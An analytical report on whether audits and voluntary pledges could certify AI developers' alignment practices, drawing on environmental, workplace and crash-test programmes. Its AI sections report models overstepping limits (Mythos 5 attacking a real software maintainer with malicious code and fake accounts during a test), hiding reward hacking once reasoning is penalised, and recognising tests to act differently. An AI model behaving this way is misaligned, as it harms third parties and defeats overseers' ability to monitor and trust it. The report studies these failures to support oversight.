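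All this concerns how OSHA ran the programme. Nobody knew whether joining made any site safer, because OSHA had never compared members with similar sites outside the programme. It had commissioned a Gallup survey, but only 34% of sites completed it and nobody validated the answers. After GAO's review, the U.S. Department of Labor announced that OSHA would evaluate the programme. OSHA's acting head also ordered the regional offices to change how they ran it (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*).

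### Audited certificates

The evidence on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is more encouraging. It is also more relevant to AI, since ISO/IEC 42001 is the same kind of standard. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and plan how to correct problems. The standard sets no limit on pollution, and a company with a poor compliance record can apply. But certification involves an outside auditor, unlike Responsible Care in the 1990s. Setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

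Potoski and Prakash measured how much time nearly 3,700 American facilities spent in violation of environmental rules. All of the facilities fell under the Clean Air Act, so certified facilities were compared with uncertified ones under the same law. Because facilities chose whether to join, they accounted for each facility's earlier compliance record and for the possibility that its performance influenced that choice. They concluded that certified facilities, as a group, complied better than they would have without the certificate.

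They had no direct evidence of the reason, but suggested that audits deter deliberate violations while the management system catches those caused by ignorance. The main weakness is that certificates were not assigned at random. If a plant hired a conscientious manager who both sought the certificate and fixed the leaks, the adjustments might miss it. The outcome is also modest for a scheme meant to exceed legal requirements, because it only shows plants meeting those requirements more often.

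Other studies measured pollution itself. *Covenants with weak swords*, based on more than 3,000 facilities, found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, again after adjusting for differences between the two groups. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* tried to separate selection from effect in a sample of thousands of factories. It found that companies with better environmental records were more likely to adopt the standard, and that they improved further after adopting it. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies would therefore have overstated the certificate's effect.

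Later work suggests the benefit is uneven. *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2019) used instrumental variables to study toxic releases by American makers of transport equipment, and concluded that encouraging certification might work for large firms. An earlier version, *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance* (Nemati, Zheng and Hu, 2016), reported a statistically significant reduction for the top 10%. Potoski and Prakash returned to the subject with data from many countries in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* (2013), and noted that researchers still disagreed about whether such programmes reduce their participants' pollution at all.

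Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides of George Mason University combined earlier results on voluntary environmental programmes in the United States in a meta-analysis covering more than 30,000 firms. According to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), a trade-press article, the programmes did not appear to improve environmental performance, and participants seemed to do worse than non-participants. If the original studies failed to account for differences between firms that joined and firms that did not, the meta-analysis has the same flaw, and an average over many programmes can hide a few that work. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that voluntary programmes usually succeed.

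There is even less evidence that certifying goods as sustainably produced has benefits. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* found only 37 studies that tried to measure the effects. Fourteen used methods likely to give credible results, and six of those found a benefit.

### Crash ratings and the untested side

Car makers compete on crash ratings published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The IIHS crashes cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. A car maker cannot avoid a bad rating by declining to join, so the selection problem largely disappears.

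By 2012 almost every new car earned a good rating in the institute's older frontal test, in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. Frontal crashes were still killing and seriously injuring drivers of good-rated cars, and about a quarter of these crashes involved only the front corner. The institute therefore introduced a small-overlap test, in which a car travelling at 40 mph strikes a rigid barrier with 25% of its width, much as it might hit a tree or a pole. Most of the car's main front structure misses the barrier, so the passenger compartment must withstand much of the force.

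Carmakers responded quickly to the small overlap front crash test. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles within four years, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating. At the start, only about 10% of tested vehicles were rated good and 40% were rated poor. By 2023, virtually every vehicle was rated good, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

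Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, examined whether cars with better ratings were safer on the road. They divided driver deaths by the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes, adjusting for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved. Drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated cars. The difference was 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal cars, but the 5% difference was not statistically significant.

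The true effect on corner crashes is probably larger, because federal records do not identify them and the study had to count all frontal crashes. For its side-impact test, the institute could look specifically at left-side crashes, and IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) reported a 70% lower risk of death for drivers of good-rated cars. Both analyses are weakened by the fact that the institute was evaluating its own tests. Careful drivers may also prefer well-rated cars, and controlling for age and sex only partly corrects for this.

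The small-overlap test had hit only the driver's side, so the institute also tested the passenger's side. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) reports passenger-side crashes of seven small SUVs that were all rated good on the driver's side. One earned a provisional rating of good, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst case, the 2015 Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open.

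The RAV4 and one other model looked different on the left and right once engineers removed the bumper covers. But two of the models that looked symmetrical also held up much worse on the passenger's side. Their makers had probably used thicker or different material on one side, which nobody could see from outside, so engineers could discover the weakness only by crashing the car.

The institute had encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, so they were not simply cheating. Even so, their designs seem to have followed the tests closely. When the institute repeated its older 40% test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, both did well. The institute attributes this to many models being sold worldwide, since countries where the driver sits on the right run that test on the right side of the car. No other organisation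 ran the small-overlap test, so makers had less reason to protect both sides against it.

Automakers began to close the gap after the institute announced it. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reported much better results in the first official passenger-side ratings, and quoted Mueller as saying that some manufacturers had been "paying attention". The institute then made a good or acceptable passenger-side rating a condition of its top award for 2018. FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018) reported that five of seven small SUVs were rated good in a round that April. By 2023, nearly all tested vehicles were rated good on both sides.

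### Which features went with improvement, and which of them AI has

| Programme | Who checked | Consequence of poor performance | Evidence of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | The companies themselves | No expulsions | None among members |
| Performance Track, to 2006 | EPA, visiting about 10% of members a year | Expulsion for missing reports or weak management systems, not for violations | Unclear |
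| Voluntary Protection Programs, to 2008 | OSHA, every three to five years for the top tier | Often none, even after a death | Unknown |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors | Weak sanctions | Some, mainly in studies of US factories |
| Small-overlap crash test | The institute's own crashes | A bad public rating | Large on the test, smaller on the road |

Outside checking is the clearest difference between ISO 14001 and Responsible Care. The two programmes also had different members and covered different industries, so comparing them cannot prove that audits caused their different results. Visits alone are not enough, since OSHA visited the members of its programme and still kept many that no longer deserved the award. AI has some outside checking, but existing audits do not judge whether a developer's alignment work succeeds.

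The studies differ on whether self-regulation needs penalties. King and Lenox argue that it probably needs explicit sanctions from well-informed outsiders. They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body, which twice passed its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. But *Covenants with weak swords* reports lower emissions under ISO 14001, despite the standard's weak monitoring and sanctions.

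Both could be right if the programmes faced different problems. An audit can help a factory that breaks rules through ignorance or poor management, even without penalties. A company that knows the standard and profits from ignoring it needs a stronger reason to comply. A frontier developer that shortens its tests to release before a rival is in the same position as that company, so penalties probably matter more for AI than they did for ISO 14001. Losing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not stop a release. The nuclear body also had the advantage that regulation limited competition between its members, whereas frontier developers compete without such limits.

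AI is furthest behind other industries in measuring outcomes. Researchers could judge the chemical industry because American law required factories to report their emissions, and crash ratings because the police record crashes and deaths. There is no public count of how often AI models deceive their developers or evade oversight. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that aviation has mandatory incident reporting, while the United States has no standardised nationwide equivalent for AI failures. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, though enforcement is still immature. Without comparable outcome data, it would be difficult to evaluate an alignment certificate the way Teoh and Monfort evaluated a crash rating.

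Car buyers can use a one-word safety rating without understanding how a passenger compartment bends in a crash. AI buyers have no comparable rating, and investors are not much better off. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

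AI does have many published tests, and competition on them can change products quickly, as it did with cars. But such competition can also reward narrow improvements, as it did with the RAV4. A developer might train a model to behave well on the published tests without changing similar behaviour elsewhere. The institute exposed this problem in cars by running an unannounced crash test, and an AI assessor could also keep some of its tests secret. Secrecy would help less with AI, however, because models, unlike cars, can increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

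## Can an outside assessor tell good alignment practice from bad?

An outside assessor can check whether a developer tested its models for deception, monitored the ones it uses internally and reported the results. Checking whether this work made the models behave as intended is much harder. Alignment assessors have no equivalent of the record of driver deaths to compare results against, and a model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test.

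### What a standard could require

An assessor can check whether a developer took a certain step, which is evidence about process, or how its models behave afterwards, which is evidence about outcomes. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that companies' work on responsible AI has concentrated on process, so outsiders learn little about results. An alignment standard could require both kinds of evidence, and at least four practices are specific enough to include in one.

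| Practice | Evidence an assessor would need | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for deception and sabotage | Test designs, complete transcripts with the model's reasoning, and the chance to run new tests | Outcome, but only under test conditions |
| Monitoring models used inside the company | Logs, a list of the systems the monitor covers, and permission to try to get past it | Process from the logs, outcome from the attempts to get past it |
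| Not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning | Training code, reward settings and interviews with the staff who ran the training | Process |
| Publishing regular risk reports | The unpublished results behind each report | Mostly process |

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, already runs tests of the first kind. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes its method for testing whether a model would sabotage safety research inside an AI company. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 tried to do so of its own accord. In other tests, described in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

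UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains why alignment tests are harder to interpret than tests of ability. One success may be enough to show that a model can do something, but good behaviour in a limited number of trials cannot show what it will do whenever it gets the opportunity. Suppose a model misbehaves in one session out of a thousand. A test of a hundred sessions would miss this about 90% of the time, yet a million sessions with customers would produce about a thousand incidents.

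Monitoring means software, often another AI model, reads what a company's internal agents do and flags anything suspicious. An assessor can tell from logs that the monitor was running, but not how much it missed. To find that out, the assessor has to play the part of a misbehaving agent and see whether the monitor flags it. UK AISI has a team that attacks frontier companies' internal monitors in this way.

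A risk report can cover many topics. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has sections on monitoring, external safety testing, cheating by the model, and the assumptions behind Google's assessment of the risk of losing control of it. An assessor can easily confirm that such a report exists and has the required sections, but needs the underlying results to confirm that the developer left out nothing embarrassing. Developers have a reason to say little because, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out, a company that documents its weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to them, while a more secretive rival avoids that exposure. A certificate could reduce this disadvantage if the assessor examined the weaknesses privately and demanded the same candour from every applicant.

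### A better measurement and worse conduct

The third practice is leaving a model's written reasoning unpenalised. In October 2026 Google published measurements suggesting that punishing a written plan to cheat is not a sensible way to discourage cheating, though it may seem like one.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, such as by writing a program that passes its tests but does not solve the problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that go with hacking became 26% more common. The share of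 hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. An assessor who counted suspicious phrases would have recorded a large improvement even though hidden misconduct had roughly quadrupled. A certification scheme that rewarded low counts would have ranked this model above one that cheated less but wrote about it openly.

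In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, which can grow during training anyway. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs. But OpenAI's researchers saw the same pattern when they penalised "bad thoughts", so the basic result does not rest on one company's run.

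A standard could therefore forbid such penalties with some confidence, and an assessor could check compliance without measuring the model's intentions. The assessor would have to inspect the settings of the training runs, not just read the company's policies. A written rule against penalising reasoning would not have prevented Google's penalty, since nobody intended it.

### Models that recognise a test

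Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model might exploit this ability by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or by acting more safely and cooperatively than it would in real use. UK AISI found in April 2026 that every model it tested could, when prompted, reliably distinguish its test scenarios from real deployment data. Models may not make this distinction unprompted, or act on it, but an assessor cannot rule out that they will.

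Keeping a test secret does not solve the problem, because a model can work out a lot from its surroundings. When UK AISI ran an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment, the agent, despite countermeasures, identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

UK AISI's analysis of an incident in its own tests shows how hard it is to interpret a model's behaviour in testing. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. In the worst case,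 it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether it would have stopped if it had known these people were real. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with simulated responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

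After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also inserted a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. An assessor who had only interviewed the model would have concluded that it understood and respected the limits.

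Five of the six other models in this experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in three models.

The exception was Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, which never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think the improvement may come partly from the model's greater awareness that it might be in an alignment test, since models that write this in their reasoning generally do not attack. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. A certifier deciding whether to give Anthropic credit therefore can't tell from the score alone whether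 the model has become safer or better at spotting tests.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real. The incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 was attacking real people when it gave the justification that nothing was real. This suggests that a failed test should count heavily against certifying a model, and that a passed test should count for much less unless the assessor has good reason to think the model did not recognise the test.

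Reading a model's reasoning is only partly helpful. Models mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that its target was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, though many human programmers also use such tools. Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. In a separate incident during Anthropic's own tests, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning made them look legitimate.

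Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) concludes that assessors need to examine what happens inside a model as well as send it questions and read its answers. This could help an assessor notice that a model had recognised a test, even if the model didn't write that it had, but it requires the developer to give the assessor access to its most valuable property.

### New models and missing pass marks

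A certificate for alignment would also go out of date quickly. In September 2026 UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. By contrast, when Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident from its own tests, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, though still at rates the company considered concerning. So an assessor who has examined one model cannot safely assume that the next will be at least as good.

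A certificate can become outdated even if the model does not change, because researchers keep inventing new tests. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which matters a great deal to anyone who relies on that reasoning to monitor the model. The test that revealed this did not exist when Google released the model, so even the most careful assessor would have missed it.

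One response is to certify the developer's procedures, which change more slowly than its models. The certificate would last longer, but it would rest mainly on evidence about process. Google's accident shows how far actual training can depart from what a company intends.

Even if an assessor could measure a model's behaviour accurately, there is no agreed standard for how good the result should be. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, acknowledged that there were no technical standards for testing frontier models' capabilities, and that assessors might therefore design their studies inconsistently. Alignment tests are newer than capability tests. Outside graders already mark companies on existential safety, but they use their own judgement rather than a threshold that developers and assessors have agreed.

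The three attacks in 25 samples that followed an explicit instruction not to attack amount to a 12% failure rate, which few people would accept. A rate of one in a thousand might be tolerable for an agent that drafts emails for a person to check, and intolerable for one that can change a power company's software. A rule that allowed no misconduct might leave nothing to certify, since UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking abilities.

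A pass mark would also have to specify the test conditions. UK AISI has shown that agents' measured abilities change when testers let them use more computing power. Another condition is whether safeguards are on. Järviniemi and colleagues switched off the filters against hacking to see the full range of behaviour, whereas Anthropic's customers use models with safeguards in place. Anthropic argues that the misconduct in its own tests is unlikely to occur in ordinary use and that the safeguards would add a layer of defence if it did. Both kinds of test are useful, but testing without safeguards is closer to a test of alignment, while testing with them is closer to a test of the product. A developer could fail one and pass the other, so a certificate that did not specify which it had passed would mislead buyers.

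Some groundwork for a standard exists. In October 2026, UK AISI published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need and said it would work with industry to develop them. Companies have been slower to commit to targets. Cheng noted that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which publicly lists some of the company's most important goals, had no alignment goal.

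### The AI Assurance Levels

An assessor who cannot be certain can still state how much confidence a conclusion deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The levels rate the audit rather than the company, so a developer could receive a damning report at the highest level.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly draw conclusions about the properties of a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the best that current practice achieves and recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine risks across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues set this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

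Auditors would take less on trust at AAL-3 and less still at AAL-4, where they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is technically or organisationally possible yet. The paper calls for research and early trials to make them so.

Depending on the audit's level and scope, auditors might examine a model's internals, the training process, how the company divides its computing power, and records of its decisions. They would also interview staff. This access matters because an auditor who relied on Google's own summary of suspicious reasoning might see only the 61% drop, while one with access to the training process could find the accidental penalty that caused it.

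Even if an AAL-4 audit ruled out deception by a company, it might not rule out deception by the company's model. Auditors at every level may look for models that pursue the wrong goals, but they would be using the same imperfect tests as everyone else. An honest developer could give auditors everything it had and still be wrong about what its model would do.

The proposal deals better with audit findings going out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Auditors would periodically review matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, review again after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes constantly. This is far more demanding than the yearly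 visits for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and it would make an auditor an almost permanent presence at the company.

### Does deeper access work?

In 2026, two companies found or fixed problems while preparing for or responding to outside reviews. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator, it came across a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. OpenAI widened the monitoring of its internal AI agents after outside reviewers reported gaps in October 2026.

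The Anthropic case is evidence that preparing for a review is useful, since the company found the missing transcripts itself before METR had examined them. A developer that has to hand over complete records has a reason to check that they are complete. But both companies were cooperating, so we can't tell from either case whether reviewers would catch something a developer was determined to hide.

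Developers often object that deep access endangers their secrets. UK AISI and Anthropic addressed this during the Mythos 5 investigation by letting a few researchers from each organisation read the full transcripts while a larger group worked from redacted ones. The two organisations published separate analyses, and UK AISI also shared the transcripts with METR for an independent review. A certifier could use the same arrangement, at least where the developer wants the investigation to succeed.

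In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. Krywko collected reactions to the proposal in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (*Scientific American*). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He argued that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

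But he also worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will become friends with the staff and then find it difficult to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Brundage and colleagues would require a waiting period before anyone moved between a developer and an audit firm, which would stop auditors from trying to get hired by the developer but would do little about friendships. Rotating the auditors might help more, but it would mean losing people who had learned how the company works.

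Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove sensitive security, legal and proprietary information from the published findings, but not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks any right to redact defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects companies to redact for political and commercial reasons. Some redaction is surely necessary, since a public description of a weak monitor would help attackers. A certifier could reduce the risk of abuse by deciding on redactions itself, or by refusing a certificate when a company withheld something important.

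The presence of auditors may also change how a model behaves. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying the apparent identity of the user. The models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user seemed to work for an AI lab, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but according to Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, newer ones no longer do. Chiodo would respond by sampling what models do when they do not expect to be observed. Steinhardt objects that such samples do not help anyone anticipate new problems. The two methods complement each other, because samples from real use reveal faults that a model hides in tests, and tests can reveal dangerous behaviour before customers encounter it.

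The last obstacle is a shortage of qualified auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they do not understand. Few organisations can assemble such a team, and those that try must compete for the same specialists with the companies they would audit.

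## Do AI developers keep safety promises that no law requires?

Most of AI developers' safety promises have had no outside assessor. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that they would test powerful new models before release, guard them against theft and publicly report the models' limits. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises. Companies made further pledges at a summit in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House in September 2026. These pledges provide the best available evidence of what developers do after committing to more than the law requires.

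### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on the evidence each had published by the end of 2024. The eight commitments were too loosely worded to mark simply as kept or broken, so the researchers split them into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and wrote criteria for each. For example, one of the four indicators for the commitment on risks to society was whether the company empowers its trust and safety team. To earn that point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

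The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, which made 480 pairs. They searched blog posts, technical reports and company policies, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. A company scored 1 if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the promises left considerable room for interpretation even after the researchers had broken them into parts.

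The average score was 53%, or 52% in the abstract Wang and colleagues published in the conference proceedings. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more than the companies' scores.

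| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 35% |
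| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them has the model. The abstract gives an average score of 17% for protecting weights, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. The detailed results give 23%, with ten at zero. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, a data-analysis software company, which gets zero in the first version and full marks in the second. In both versions, most companies had published nothing to show that they were protecting their weights as promised.

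### Silence and generous marking

A company can score zero in this study because it kept its promise but published no evidence of it. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company with excellent but secret protection for its weights would get the same zero as a company with no protection. Secrecy is sometimes reasonable, because a detailed description of a security system can help attackers. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each weight-security indicator was met by at least one company, so others could probably disclose more without much risk.

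Other scores are too high. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they make neither. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. If we exclude this commitment, the average across the remaining 26 indicators is about 47%.

Wang and colleagues also gave companies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was vague. They gave credit for constructive steps even when a company was also doing something that worked against them. For example, Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

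Vague promises allow weak compliance. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman discusses "bug bounties", which are payments to outsiders for reporting faults. He says the bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment but excluded important problems, such as getting a model to help with misuse, and that OpenAI's excluded problems with its models entirely. Yet Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of 2024, gave OpenAI full marks for rewarding outside reports. OpenAI may have improved its bounty in the meantime, or the two assessments may have been based on different standards.

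The indicator for red-teaming has a similar problem, because it records whether a company tests its models but not how carefully. OpenAI got full marks, but Transformer cites a Washington Post report that the company rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024, in a week. According to a whistleblower, staff planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch.

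Little in the 2023 commitments concerns alignment directly. The closest part is a list of dangers that red-teaming should cover, which includes a model's ability to copy itself. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for everything on the list. Stein-Perlman said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication. Meta replied that it did not test for this specifically but did test whether its models could carry out cyberattacks by themselves, which might be a step towards self-replication.

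### Did signing change anything?

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's existing business practices were already closer to the commitments. The extra two months cannot explain much of the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off.

The gap in scores is even wider between members of the Frontier Model Forum and other companies. The Forum's six members averaged 74% and took the top six places, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. This comparison overlaps heavily with the previous one, because the first seven signatories were the Forum's six members and Inflection, a smaller developer. Inflection scored 37%, much like the companies that signed in September. This suggests that signing early did little by itself, although one company is limited evidence.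 The Forum's members may have scored well because they are large companies with established safety teams, or because the Forum's published technical guidance helped them.

None of this shows that the pledge made any company safer. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed it, and only once. They had no comparison group for estimating what those companies would have done without the pledge, so the selection problem in studies of environmental programmes is worse here.

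A better study would apply the same 30 indicators to what each company had published before July 2023, and to developers that never signed. Few developers are suitable for the second comparison. xAI and the French company Mistral AI did not sign the White House commitments, but both signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, more than seven months before the cut-off, so they too had made pledges by then.

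The wording of the 2023 text would complicate even that study. The first version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and any other model available in July 2023. For the September group, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company that never built such a model had nothing to test under the pledge. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each company's main model at the end of 2024. That makes the scores comparable, but some low scores may not indicate broken promises.

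### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Nine of them had also signed the White House commitments. The other seven included xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could check whether a company had met this commitment, because it required a public document by a set date.

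Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, and Google published one a few days before the Seoul summit, so this part of the pledge required little more of them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and released the final version in August. Mistral AI and Zhipu appear to have published nothing comparable in time.

The Meta, Microsoft and Amazon frameworks all appeared just as they fell due, which is some of the best evidence that a voluntary promise changed what developers did. The companies might have published them eventually anyway, perhaps to satisfy customers or prepare for regulation, but the deadline probably made them publish sooner. Their timing is weaker evidence of better alignment practices, because a company can publish a framework on time and then not follow it.

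Companies can also use one piece of work to satisfy several pledges. Anthropic maintains a public page that matches its practices to its promises. In the July 2026 version, its RSP counts towards the Seoul commitments, towards a separate business pledge also made in Seoul, and towards a G7 code of conduct. Wang and colleagues praise the page as something every large developer could copy, but note that it does not prove that Anthropic meets any particular standard. A long list of pledges may therefore add little, because a developer that has done the work for one can sign the next with almost no extra work.

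### The 2026 Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals with alignment more explicitly. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, in whose place the White House listed SpaceX, another Musk company, in December. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should establish:

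1. Internal controls that monitor the abilities and alignment of its models, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors.

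The first layer applies "during training and deployment", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, so a company can't meet it with a single round of tests before release. The reference to hacking followed incidents at three signatories. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

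The companies largely wrote these promises themselves. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated the draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the chief executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

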